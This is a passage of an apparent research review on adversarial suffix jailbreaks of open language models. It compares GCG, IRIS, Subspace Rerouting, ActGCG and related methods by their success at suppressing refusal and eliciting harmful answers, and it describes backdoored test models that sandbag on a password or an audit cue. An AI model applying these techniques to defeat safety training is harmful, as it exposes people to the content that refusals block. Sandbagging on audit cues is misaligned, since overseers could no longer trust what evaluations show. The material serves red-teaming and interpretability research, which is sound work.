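Cakar and colleagues used each loss to optimise one suffix for many requests, running every search for 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They kept the suffix with the lowest training loss and tested it on requests the search had not used. For comparison, they also ran GCG with its usual target phrases for 200 steps and ablated the refusal direction directly. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

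| Method | Layers measured or edited | Positions measured or edited | Phrase metric | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | none | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | none | none | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Token | all | one | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer | one | all in prompt | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | one | one | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Single | one | one | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| All | all | all in prompt | 91 | 9 | 1 |
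| Ablation | all | all, including reply | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The All suffix comes close to ablation only at avoiding the listed refusal phrases, though Cakar and colleagues describe it as "approaching the ablation ceiling". It gains 52 points over no attack by the phrase metric, where ablation gains 59, but only one point by the HarmBench classifier, where ablation gains 62.

The classifier scores also weaken the claim that aiming at the refusal direction makes the search more efficient. Cakar and colleagues base that claim on the phrase scores, where every activation objective matches or beats GCG after 200 steps. On the HarmBench classifier, the best of these objectives is Single, which scores 4% to GCG's 0%. Llama Guard instead gives All the highest score, 9%, but it may be flagging replies on a dangerous topic that don't supply what the request asked for.

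### What 200 steps can show

GCG's score of zero suggests that these searches were too short. Other groups' GCG suffixes for many requests did much better on the same model, scoring 20.0% on the HarmBench classifier in tests by Arditi and colleagues and 43.7% in tests by Xiao and colleagues. The test requests and other conditions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but GCG can clearly score above zero on this model. If 200 steps weren't enough for the standard objective to produce any harmful answers, they may not have been enough for the new objectives either. The experiment therefore can't show how close a longer search along the refusal direction would come to ablation's 62%.

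The published results also don't show how far the projections fell. The All suffix might have brought the refusal component close to zero without producing harmful answers, which would mean the objective was wrong. Or it might have left much of the component in place, which would mean the search failed to meet the objective. These problems call for different remedies, but attack success rates alone can't distinguish them.

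Cakar and colleagues think the high phrase score for All suggests that the model represents refusal across many layers and positions, though they acknowledge that a broader loss may simply give the optimiser more useful gradients. A broader loss didn't always score higher, since Single beat both Layer and Token on all three metrics despite measuring fewer places than either.

An earlier workshop abstract of the work, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reported the opposite ranking. It said that suppressing refusal at a single layer and position worked better than suppressing it globally, and concluded that refusal is localised. In the published table, All scores better on the phrase metric and Llama Guard, while Single scores better on the HarmBench classifier. Each objective has just one suffix, and the classifier scores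 differ by only a few points, so the results can't support either conclusion about where the model represents refusal.

Random variation between searches could easily be larger than these differences. In the 2024 workshop paper *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues optimised 50 GCG suffixes for Llama-2, each on a different harmful request. A suffix succeeded on its own request 34% of the time, as judged by Llama Guard 2. The best suffix succeeded on 88% of all 50 requests. They chose and scored that suffix on the same requests, so 88% is somewhat optimistic, but it shows how much suffixes from the same method can vary. Restarting GCG with different random seeds also gave suffixes of widely varying strength.

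### Adding refusal suppression to a target phrase

Huang and colleagues got much better results by combining the two kinds of objective. Their method, IRIS, keeps a target reply and adds a penalty on the refusal direction:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid x,s) + \beta \sum_{a} (\hat{r}\cdot a)^2.$$

The sum covers the activations at the last input token in every layer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss depends only on the target reply when $\beta = 0$ and only on the refusal component when $\beta = 1$. The $\beta = 1$ case is almost the same as the Token version above.

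IRIS also replaces the stock opening that GCG uses as its target $y$. Huang and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, recorded what the model then wrote, and used that text as the target for the unedited model. The model would write this text itself if it weren't refusing, so it should be easier to elicit than a sentence someone else composed.

IRIS was tested on Llama-3 with 50 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with a separate suffix optimised for each request over 500 steps. The success rate, measured with Llama Guard 2, rose from 2% with plain GCG to 50% with IRIS, and to 56% after the balance between the two terms of the IRIS objective was tuned. AutoDAN, a genetic search for readable prompts, also reached 2%. This is strong evidence that information about the refusal direction can help a prompt search, because Llama Guard 2 checks for harmful content and plain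 GCG rarely succeeded.

Most of the gain seems to come from the refusal penalty. With the penalty in place, Huang and colleagues found that using the model's own text as the target instead of a stock opening raised success by just over 6%, a small part of the 48-point gain. They also tried settings of $\beta$ from 0 to 1, and an intermediate value did best, so the penalty was more useful alongside a target reply than alone. Unlike a loss on the refusal component alone, a target reply rewards suffixes that preserve the content of the request, because the model can't write the start of a relevant answer without it.

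This may help explain why IRIS did so much better than the suffixes that Cakar and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. IRIS searched for more than twice as many steps, on a different model, and fitted each suffix to one request. A fair comparison would run both objectives on the same model for the same number of steps.

The suffixes also worked on models that Huang and colleagues hadn't used in the search. They tested the most broadly effective suffix for Llama-3 on 50 new requests. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plain GCG succeeded 2% of the time and GCG with the IRIS objective 22%. AutoDAN, which starts from a handwritten prompt, went from 56% to 76% with the same objective. The conference version, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025), adds success rates for two reasoning models, 66% on o3-mini and 90%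 on deepseek-reasoner. People outside OpenAI can't edit its models' activations, but a direction measured in an open model helped to find text that worked on them.

Llama Guard 2 may have undercounted these successes. IRIS suffixes sometimes produced replies in foreign languages or in code, and Huang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 often missed harmful replies of this kind. They checked some replies by hand.

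### Subspace Rerouting

Winninger and colleagues dropped the target reply and still reported high success rates. Their method, Subspace Rerouting, defines a region of activation space associated with acceptable requests, then uses a GCG-style search to move the prompt's activations into it. The loss is the sum of the distances from that region at a few chosen layers.

They defined the region in two main ways. The first trains a linear probe at each chosen layer, a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether the request is harmful. The search then changes the suffix until the probes classify the prompt as harmless. The second sets a target for the activation's projection onto the refusal direction. If $p$ is the projection for the original request, the target is $(1+a)p$, where $a$ sets the strength. For a projection of 2, an $a$ of −1 gives a target of 0, as in ablation, and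 an $a$ of −2 gives a target of −2. A third version, which targets particular attention heads, worked much less well.

The table gives their success rates in percent on AdvBench requests. The researchers filtered out replies with refusal phrases, had a language model judge whether the rest were harmful, and checked ambiguous cases by hand.

| Model | Probes | Refusal direction | GCG | No attack |
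|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91 | 95 | 85 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88 | 53 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84 | 54 | 53 | 0 |

The 80–95% range the paper reports comes from taking the better of the two versions for each model. The version based on the refusal direction ranges from 40% to 95%, and the 95% is for a Qwen model that is already easy to jailbreak. On that model, targeting randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as targeting the ones thought to matter for safety, which suggests that almost any disturbance would work. Targeting the refusal direction gave a large gain only on the two Llama models, and on Gemma it gave no real advantage over GCG.

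The gap between the probes and the refusal direction is puzzling. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a vector of weights, and Winninger and colleagues found that this vector pointed roughly along $\hat{r}$, so both versions should push the activations the same way. The researchers suspect that their loss for the refusal direction was a poor choice. If so, how a search measures progress along a direction matters a good deal, even when the direction is right.

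The searches were fast because the model needs to run only as far as the last layer being measured, whereas GCG has to run the whole model to find the probability of its target phrase. On Llama 3.2 1B, some searches took 14 seconds and needed only three added tokens.

### A different judge

Akar scored the outputs from Winninger and colleagues with the HarmBench classifier and got substantially lower success rates than the published ones. He attributes the difference to the choice of judge.

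He also ran the refusal-direction version on Gemma 2 2B, with one harmful request from each of 22 categories. Every reply avoided the listed refusal phrases, for a phrase score of 100%, but the HarmBench classifier labeled only one of the 22 replies harmful (4.5%). When he measured the projection at all the template tokens after the request instead of only the last one, the phrase score stayed at 100% and the HarmBench score rose to five replies (22.7%). On the same requests, plain GCG had a phrase score of 36.4% and a HarmBench score of 13.6%.

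Akar's runs repeat the pattern in the Llama-2 results, with different code and a different model family. In both cases, a search aimed only at the refusal direction nearly eliminated refusal phrases but seldom produced the requested harmful content. His runs don't show that the published 54% for Gemma was wrong, because his loss used cosine similarity, unlike the paper's, and a sample of 22 is too small to rank these methods.

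The choice of judge can't explain every difference between studies. Cakar and colleagues' suffixes scored at most 9% on either of their classifiers, while IRIS scored 50% on Llama Guard 2. But because scores depend on the judge, a reported gain from a refusal-direction objective is hard to interpret without a score from at least one classifier, and preferably two.

### Starting from a suffix that worked before

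Some gains attributed to internal directions come from giving the search a better starting point. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) introduced compliance-refusal initialisation. They run an attack on a set of training requests and keep the resulting suffixes. For each new request, they start from the stored suffix with the lowest loss on that request.

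They justify this by measuring activations. For each layer, they took the average difference between activations on prompts with a jailbreak and on the same prompts without one, then averaged over the layers to get what they call a compliance direction. They computed this direction at several stages of GCG's search on Llama-2, from step 100 to step 500, and found cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.98, so the direction changed little after step 100. They argue that a suffix from an earlier attack has already moved the prompt some way along this direction, so the new search doesn't have to move it as far.

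On 50 HarmBench requests to Llama-2, GCG succeeded 50% of the time from its standard start and 100% of the time from the best of 25 stored suffixes. The median number of steps to success fell from 185 to 2. Starting from a random stored suffix, GCG succeeded 78% of the time, so reusing suffixes and choosing among them each contributed about half of the gain. LeVi and colleagues limited GCG to testing 16 swaps per step instead of the usual 512, so a good start helps more here than it would in a full search.

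The method chooses a starting suffix by the ordinary loss on a target phrase and never aims at the refusal direction, so these results don't show that aiming at it works. LeVi and colleagues found that a lower starting loss went with a shorter search, with a median rank correlation of 0.74 across requests. That correlation doesn't involve activations, so the link to a compliance direction remains an interpretation. They also counted a GCG attack as successful if the reply contained no listed refusal phrase, so the 100% success rate is open to the same doubt as the 91% that Cakar and colleagues reported.

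### How later layers can restore refusal

A suffix can meet its target at one layer without changing the model's reply. Winninger and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, using the probe version of their method and three added tokens. When they targeted only one layer, about a third of the way through the model, the search made the probe there classify the prompt as harmless. But the probes at later layers soon classified it as harmful again, and the model refused on every attempt.

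Adding a second target near the end of the model raised the success rate to 54%. In the failed attempts, the prompt had returned to the harmful side in the middle layers. With a third target between the first two, every attempt succeeded, and the probes classified the prompt as harmless from the first target layer to the end. This is direct evidence that later layers can undo a change that a suffix made in earlier ones. It fits the OLMo-3 result, where removing the refusal direction at a single layer left most refusals in place.

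The effect probably depends on depth. Winninger and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction at each layer of four models. In all four, the directions were nearly identical from about two thirds of the way through the model, but less alike in earlier layers. A change made in the later layers is therefore more likely to persist than one made while the representation is still developing. They hadn't compared enough combinations of layers to draw a firm conclusion, and that comparison used only one small model.

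Suffixes can also keep the refusal component low for longer than some direct edits do. Winninger and colleagues compared successful suffixes with steering at the same four layers. After each steering edit, the component rose again in later layers, but with the suffixes it stayed negative through the rest of the model, including at layers the search hadn't targeted. The comparison is biased towards the suffixes because it excluded those that failed and gave the search a stronger target than the steering edit. Full ablation prevents the component from rising again by removing it at every layer.

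Recovery in later layers could explain the low HarmBench score for Single, which measured only one layer. It is a weaker explanation for All, because All measured every layer, though the average could still be low if a few layers had a large refusal component.

### How the reply can restore refusal

Every loss on the projection in these experiments covers only the prompt. The refusal component could therefore be near zero at the last template token and grow again a few words into the reply. Ablation prevents this by editing the generated tokens too.

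None of these experiments tested this explanation. One test would be to record the projection onto the refusal direction at each token of the reply, with and without the suffix, and check whether it rises before the reply turns evasive. Another would be to keep the suffix in the prompt and ablate the direction only while the model writes the reply. If that combination produced harmful answers and the suffix alone didn't, the suffix alone probably fails because the projection recovers during the reply.

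IRIS partly protects against this because its target reply extends the loss to the first generated tokens. The loss doesn't cover tokens after the target reply, but by then the model has begun an answer and may continue it.

### How a suffix can damage the request

The search can also lower the projection by changing how the model interprets the request. In the earlier toy example, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and a component of 1 at right angles to it, along (0.8, −0.6). Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the first component to 0 and leaves the second at 1. A suffix might instead produce (−4, 3). The projection onto $\hat{r}$ is then −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so the loss is the same as for ablation, but the second component has gone from 1 to −5. If that component carried information about what the user wanted, the model would no longer refuse, but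 it wouldn't give a useful answer either.

Replies like these would score well on a phrase metric and badly on a harm classifier, as the suffixes from Cakar and colleagues did. Winninger and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which many of their suffixes made a model discuss a weapon named in the request but then write harmless code with classes named after the weapon. They blame their training data, in which most harmful requests were about hacking. A probe trained on such data can register a change of subject as a change from harmful to harmless.

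This observation covers only some replies and doesn't show how often it happens. One result is weak evidence against the explanation. Winninger and colleagues added a second term to the refusal-direction loss to keep the part of the activation perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ close to its original value, but it made little difference. If the searches were seriously damaging that part, penalising the damage should have helped. However, Winninger and colleagues measured it only at a few layers and at the last token, so the damage may have been elsewhere.

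A more decisive test would add the All suffix to requests given to the Llama-2 model with its refusal direction ablated. Without a suffix, that model gives harmful answers to 62% of requests. If the rate stayed near 62% with the suffix, the suffix would have left the request intact, so its failure in the unedited model would have to come from refusal it hadn't removed. If the rate fell towards 1%, the suffix itself would be spoiling the answers.

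### Refusal outside the measured direction

A model may also refuse through directions that the loss doesn't measure. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) compared ablating several directions at once with methods that ablate only one. On HarmBench requests, ablating several gave the highest success rate on all eight models tested. Ablating one direction thus leaves some refusals in place, and a suffix that lowered only the component along that direction would leave them too.

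This can't explain most of the gap on Llama-2, however, because Cakar and colleagues used the same single direction for the suffix searches and for ablation, and ablating it was enough to get harmful answers to 62% of requests. Other directions could account for the difference between 1% and 62% only if the suffix strengthened them, or if ablation weakened them in later layers and the suffix didn't. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction can weaken others in later layers, but nobody has checked whether suffixes aimed at one direction also do this.

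## Searching for suffixes that reproduce a steering vector

A search that only lowers the component along the refusal direction leaves the rest of the activation free to change, so the suffix may also distort the meaning of the request. A stricter test is to search for a suffix that reproduces the whole activation that steering would produce. Akar ran this test in his bachelor's thesis, which appears to be the most direct attempt so far to imitate a steering vector with text. The experiments used only 30 test prompts for German and between 22 and 60 for refusal, mostly with a single random seed, so differences of a few points mean little.

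### Matching the whole activation

Akar's method, ActGCG, keeps GCG's search and changes the loss. It first runs the model on a prompt without a suffix, adds the steering vector at the template tokens between the prompt and the reply, and records the resulting activations at four layers. These are the target. It then searches for a suffix that brings the model's own activations at the same tokens close to the target, with no steering. The loss is the total squared distance,

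$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{p \in P} \lVert a_{\ell,p}(x,s) - t_{\ell,p} \rVert^2,$$

where $a_{\ell,p}(x,s)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and template position $p$ on prompt $x$ with suffix $s$, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is the target there. $L$ is the set of four layers and $P$ the set of template positions.

In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers, and the steering vector (0, 1.5) makes the model answer in German. An English prompt gives (2, 1) at a template token. Steering at strength 2 adds (0, 3), so the target is (2, 4). Suffix A produces (2, 3) and suffix B produces (5, 4). B matches the target's German component exactly, so a loss that measured only that component would be lower for B. But B also changes the first number by 3, so its squared distance from the target is 9, while A's is 1. If the first number represented the question's topic, the model would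 probably answer the question in German with suffix A but write in German about something else with suffix B.

ActGCG therefore penalises damage that a loss on one direction cannot measure. But its target is much harder to match. By the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, the search almost surely cannot reach the target exactly and can only approach it.

### Answering in German

Akar first tried Turkish but found that the models knew too little of it, so he used German. To build the German vector, he paired German questions and answers with their English counterparts, took the activation near the end of each answer, and subtracted the mean English activation from the mean German one. He then optimised a separate 20-token suffix for each of 30 English prompts. He used a language-detection program to check whether each reply was in German, and counted repetitive text as a failure.

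The table gives success rates in percent. For comparison, Akar ran plain GCG on two of the models, using the German for "Here is my answer in German:" as the target phrase.

| Model | ActGCG | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7 | – |

Akar notes that GCG might have done better with another target phrase. He also tried the cosine loss from Subspace Rerouting on Gemma. It reached 40.0% when computed on only the last template token and 53.3% when computed on all the template tokens. Using more positions seems to have helped, and matching the whole activation helped more.

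Text can produce this behaviour, because anyone can type a request for an answer in German. The experiment shows that an activation target can guide a token search from a row of x's to text that works. When the search started from "Please answer in German" instead, two models scored the same as before and the two Qwen models scored slightly lower. Akar takes this as a sign that the search doesn't preserve the coherence of its starting text, because it changes tokens one at a time.

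### Suppressing refusal

For refusal, Akar computed a difference of means from the requests that Arditi and colleagues used, then subtracted it instead of adding it. He tested on the same 22 harmful requests as in his Subspace Rerouting runs, so each request accounts for 4.5 percentage points. The table gives success rates in percent when each request has its own suffix.

| Model | Method | HarmBench classifier | Phrase metric |
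|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ActGCG | 27.3 | 90.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GCG | 13.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ActGCG | 40.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GCG | 50.0 | 100 |

Without any suffix, the HarmBench rate was between 4.5% and 13.6% on the four models he studied, so the suffixes did have an effect. But ActGCG's suffixes were not clearly better than GCG's at getting harmful answers. ActGCG got three more than GCG on Gemma and two fewer on Qwen. Across both models, ActGCG succeeded in 15 of 44 attempts and GCG in 14.

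Matching whole activations also left a gap between the two metrics. On Gemma, the suffixes removed refusal phrases from 20 of 22 replies, but the classifier found the requested harm in only six.

### A weak target and an imperfect match

A suffix can fail because it doesn't bring the model close enough to the steered state, or because the steered state wouldn't have produced the behaviour anyway. To tell these causes apart on Gemma, Akar tested the steered state directly. He added the steering vector at the template tokens in the four layers, left out the suffix, and let the model reply.

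| Task and metric | Steering at the template tokens | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.0% (27 of 30) | 86.7% (26 of 30) |
| Refusal, HarmBench classifier | 50.0% (11 of 22) | 27.3% (6 of 22) |
| Refusal, phrase metric | 81.8% (18 of 22) | 90.9% (20 of 22) |

For German, the suffixes had one fewer success than steering. For refusal, they scored 72.7 points below a perfect HarmBench score. Steering fails on half the requests, which accounts for 50 of those points, and using a suffix instead loses the other 22.7. By this count, about two thirds of the shortfall comes from a weak steering vector and one third from suffixes that reproduce it imperfectly.

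The split is rough because there were only 22 requests. The 95% confidence intervals are about 31% to 69% for steering and about 13% to 48% for the suffixes. Steering and the suffixes may also have failed on different requests.

Judged by the phrase scores, the suffixes succeeded on two more requests than the steering they were imitating. This doesn't fit Akar's description of the target's success as a cap on the suffix's. A suffix never copies the steered state exactly, and its other effects can also stop the model from using refusal phrases, whether or not a harmful answer follows.

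The target may be weak partly because Akar steered only at the template tokens and not during the reply, when refusal can return. Raising the steering strength by half did not help, leaving the HarmBench rate at 50.0%, and doubling it lowered the rate to 40.9%.

Steering vectors are also unreliable in general. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors for a range of behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Depending on the kind of prompt, between 29% and 43% of test samples moved away from the intended behaviour. The paper attributes this to behaviours that are poorly separated in the model's activations. Harmful and harmless requests are usually easy to separate, so that isn't obviously the problem here. But a vector built from requests contains no information about what a harmful answer looks like. Akar suspects his refusal vector has more to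 do with avoiding refusal phrases than with giving the harmful content.

### How close the suffixes came

Akar also recorded the distance to the target while optimising suffixes on many prompts at once. In both tasks the distance fell quickly at first and changed little after about 100 steps. He saw no strong difference between the curves for German and for refusal, although the behaviour differed greatly.

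He plotted each distance as a fraction of its starting value, which weakens that comparison because two runs can fall by the same fraction and end at different distances. If the refusal suffixes did match about as well as the German ones, then the same error must disrupt a harmful answer more than a German one. This is plausible because a model that has begun a reply in German will tend to continue in German, whereas a model with safety training can turn evasive at any point in a harmful answer.

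Akar got somewhat better results by doubling the number of search steps from 250 to 500. The HarmBench rate rose from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma (one more request) and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen3-1.7B (three more). The Qwen rate is slightly above GCG's 50.0%, but GCG ran for only half as many steps.

Weaker steering is easier for a suffix to match because the target stays closer to what the model would produce by itself, but matching it is also less useful. Across Gemma and Qwen3-1.7B together, suffixes aimed at a refusal target of half the usual strength did slightly better than those aimed at the full-strength target, even though the half-strength steering itself produced harmful answers to only 22.7% of requests on Gemma.

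### Replacing the tokens with free vectors

To see how much of the difficulty comes from having to use real tokens, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with a soft suffix of the same length and optimised it against the same loss. The table gives the percentage of replies in German.

| Model | Steering strength of the target | Token suffix | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.0 | 53.3 | 96.7 |
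| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 96.7 | 70.0 |

On Gemma at strength 1.0, the soft suffix did better than the token suffixes by 43 points, and Akar concludes that the discrete search is a real limitation. But the gap almost disappears when the target is stronger. On Qwen at strength 2.0, the token suffixes did better because the soft suffix often led to empty replies. Akar thinks the vector was so strong that it pushed the activations to extreme values. The token suffixes may have avoided this because they can't move the activations as far toward the target.

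The 43-point gap is also uncertain. When Akar ran the token search on Gemma at higher numerical precision, the success rate at strength 1.0 rose from 53.3% to 70.0%, which he considers within the normal variation between random seeds. The test can't show whether no suitable token suffixes exist or GCG failed to find them.

When Akar converted soft suffixes into text by replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary, the resulting suffixes produced no German replies. This is an extreme case of the projection gap, and it came from a method that did not use real tokens until the last step.

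Akar tested soft suffixes only on German, so nobody knows whether they would close the 22.7-point gap between token suffixes and steering for refusal on Gemma. If a soft suffix reached steering's 50%, the gap would come from the tokens or from the search over them. If it stayed near 27% despite a close match, the gap would have to come from something the loss function doesn't measure, such as the layers between the four targets.

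### Putting the text before the prompt

Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change the activations at the prompt's own tokens. Akar tested whether this helps by optimising prefixes for German on Gemma with two targets. One covered only the template tokens, as before, and the other also covered the prompt's tokens.

| Target | Strength 1.0 | Strength 2.0 | Strength 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens only | 16.7 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
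| Prompt and template tokens | 23.3 | 33.3 | 30.0 |

Every prefix result is below the 86.7% that suffixes reached at strength 2.0. Adding the prompt's tokens to the target made the results worse at the two higher strengths, probably because the same number of tokens then had to satisfy many more conditions. So for German, the activations that a suffix can't change don't seem to be the main obstacle. This may not apply to refusal, where the model represents the harm at the end of the request, before any suffix begins.

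### One suffix for many prompts and models

Akar also optimised single suffixes on 20 German prompts or 22 harmful requests together, then tested them on new prompts and on other models. He tested the other models with the prompts from the search. The table gives success rates in percent, and the HarmBench classifier judged the refusal results.

| Suffix optimised on | Tested on | German | Refusal |
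|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | the same model, new prompts | 73.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 1.1 2B | 65.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | the same model, new prompts | 80.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 60.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | the same model, new prompts | 96.7 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 95.0 | 4.5 |

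The refusal suffixes worked on new requests to the same model, including requests from categories that the search had not used, but they mostly failed on other models. Four of the five transfer rates are no higher than the 4.5% to 13.6% that Akar's main models gave without any suffix.

The shared suffixes make it harder to tell how much of the shortfall comes from a weak target and how much from an imperfect match. On the 22 requests used in the search, Gemma's shared suffix scored 45.5%, one request short of steering, while separate suffixes scored 27.3%. Each separate search could in principle have found the shared suffix, so either those searches worked poorly or a closer match to the target doesn't reliably produce more harmful answers. The difference is four requests, which could also be chance. Still, a better search might close much of the gap between the separate suffixes and steering.

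Akar then had a larger language model rewrite the shared suffix as readable text halfway through the search. This helped a great deal for German. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the Gemma suffix succeeded on 96.7% of new prompts and on every prompt given to Gemma 2 9B, where the unreadable suffix had reached 5.0%. The final distance to the target hardly changed, so the improvement probably came from the readable text acting as an ordinary instruction to answer in German, which any chat model can follow. For refusal, rewriting generally lowered the success rate. Safety training works against any plain instruction to answer harmful requests, so readable text lacks that advantage.

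### From a suffix back to a vector

If a suffix imitates a steering vector, we should be able to recover a steering vector from the suffix. Akar tested this on Gemma with his German suffixes. For each prompt, he took the activations with the suffix and subtracted those without it, at the template tokens in the four layers. He then removed the suffix and added this difference to the activations as a steering vector.

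The vectors worked, though less well than the suffixes. When he steered each prompt with the vector from its own suffix, 50.0% of replies were in German at strength 1.0 and 63.3% at strength 2.0. A single vector averaged over all 30 prompts raised those rates to 66.7% and 80.0%. Averaging probably cancels changes specific to one prompt or one odd suffix and keeps what the suffixes have in common.

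Steering at strength 1.0 succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the suffixes themselves, even though the edit exactly recreates the suffix's effect at the template tokens, at least in the first of the four layers. Part of the suffix's influence must therefore reach the reply in another way. The simplest explanation is that the reply's tokens attend directly to the suffix, which steering at the template tokens leaves out. Adding the full difference again at each later layer also distorts the copy, but overshooting doesn't look like the main problem, because doubling the strength improved the results.

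A condition derived in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) helps explain why a fixed vector can only approximate a prompt. For one attention layer, a steering vector $r$ has exactly the same effect as a prompt when

$$M_h\, r = u_h - c_h.$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the attending position, $u_h$ is what attention adds there with the prompt, and $c_h$ is what it would add with the steered attention weights but the original contents. The matrix $M_h$ converts $r$ into a change in the output. Because $u_h$, $c_h$ and $M_h$ all depend on $h$, a vector that solves the equation at one position will generally not solve it at the next.

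The recovered vector also may not be the only one that works. *Steer Like the LLM* trained steering methods to imitate prompts and found that quite different vectors could bring the activations about equally close to those the prompt produced. Akar tried recovery only on German, as with the soft suffixes. Nobody has tested whether a vector taken from his refusal suffixes would produce harmful answers or only replies without refusal phrases.

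### What makes a target optimisable

Two tasks are too few to show why German is easier than refusal, but research on prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, usually sparse autoencoder features, has compared hundreds of targets.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) assembled 205 such features from Gemma and Llama models in *ContextBench*. Their main method was Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), a version of GCG that also favours natural text. On about 100 Gemma features, EPO's prompts beat the strongest examples from a text collection roughly 95% of the time. Features that respond to many related words were easier to activate strongly than features that respond to a single word. This variety mattered most, ahead of how often a feature is active and whether it responds to one token or a whole passage.

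Variety probably helps because it lets the search make measurable progress with single-token swaps. Suppose a feature responds only when two particular tokens stand next to each other. If the prompt contains neither, every single-token swap leaves the activation at zero, so a useful first swap scores the same as a useless one. If many tokens each activate the feature a little, the search can increase the activation one swap at a time.

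A test with hidden passwords shows the same difficulty. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens, presumably because the model's answers don't change until the password is complete.

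Another of Graham and colleagues' models gave wrong answers when the prompt contained signs of an audit. Searching for prompts that produced wrong answers never recovered this trigger. They then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger from the model's activations and used EPO to search for prompts that matched the probe's direction. The resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. This is strong evidence that an internal target can be much easier to optimise than the model's output. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which is a large hint. The model was also designed so that the trigger and the behaviour were closely tied, whereas the refusal direction has no such tie to a complete harmful answer.

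Cardoso and colleagues turned the difficulty of a target into a number. They ran GCG from several starting prompts, averaged the activation over every run and every step, and compared it with the strongest activation found in a text collection:

$$H = \left(\frac{1}{S\,T\,a_{\max}} \sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\!\big(a_s^{(t)},\, 0\big)\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of runs, $T$ is the number of steps, $a_s^{(t)}$ is the activation in run $s$ at step $t$, and $a_{\max}$ is the strongest activation in the collection. If $a_{\max}$ is 10 and two runs give activations of 0, 5, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 0, 5, the average is 3.75 and $H$ is 10/3.75, or about 2.7. A hardness near 1 means that the search reaches the level of natural text almost immediately from every starting point.

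This score depends on both the target and the search. A feature gets a high score whether GCG finds it slowly but reliably or never finds it. Half of the layers Akar targeted in Gemma are in the last third of the model, where GCG also did worse on features.

Targets can also conflict. Cardoso and colleagues tried to activate two features at the same position and found some pairs impossible, for instance when each feature responded only to its own narrow set of tokens. Pairing a narrow feature with one that responds to a general topic was easier, because the prompt could set the topic first and end on the right token. ActGCG tries to match thousands of numbers at once, which leaves far more room for conflict. For refusal, the target is a state in which the model has kept the content of a harmful request but has no inclination to refuse it. Safety training may have made that combination rare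 for any real text. The German target only combines a question with a readiness to answer in German, which ordinary prompts produce all the time.

GCG can fail to find text that reproduces a target activation even when such text is known to exist. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took activations that real documents had produced in Qwen3.6-27B and looked for other text that would produce similar ones. They measured the match by cosine similarity, after subtracting the average activation.

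| Method | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| GCG, one string of 32 tokens | 0.39 |
| Best match in a 10-million-token text collection | 0.57 |
| Trained text generator, average attempt | 0.76 |
| Trained text generator, best of 64 attempts | 0.85 |

The generator is a copy of the same model, trained to take a direction as input and write text that produces it. GCG did worse than searching through existing text, even though it used 82 times as much compute per target as the generator used for its 64 attempts. The comparison isn't quite even, because the generator could write up to 64 tokens and had prior training that took a lot of compute, and GCG ran on only 64 of the 486 targets. But the generator still averaged 0.75 on those same 64 targets. Much of GCG's shortfall therefore came from poor search, and some of ActGCG's may have too.

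The generator reached a similarity of only about 0.05 for random directions. It failed to activate about 11% of sparse-autoencoder features in eight attempts, mostly rare features and ones that depend on position or layout. It missed 29% of the features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. A language model given examples could write text that activates the missed features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that for such features the direction alone doesn't determine what context the text must supply.

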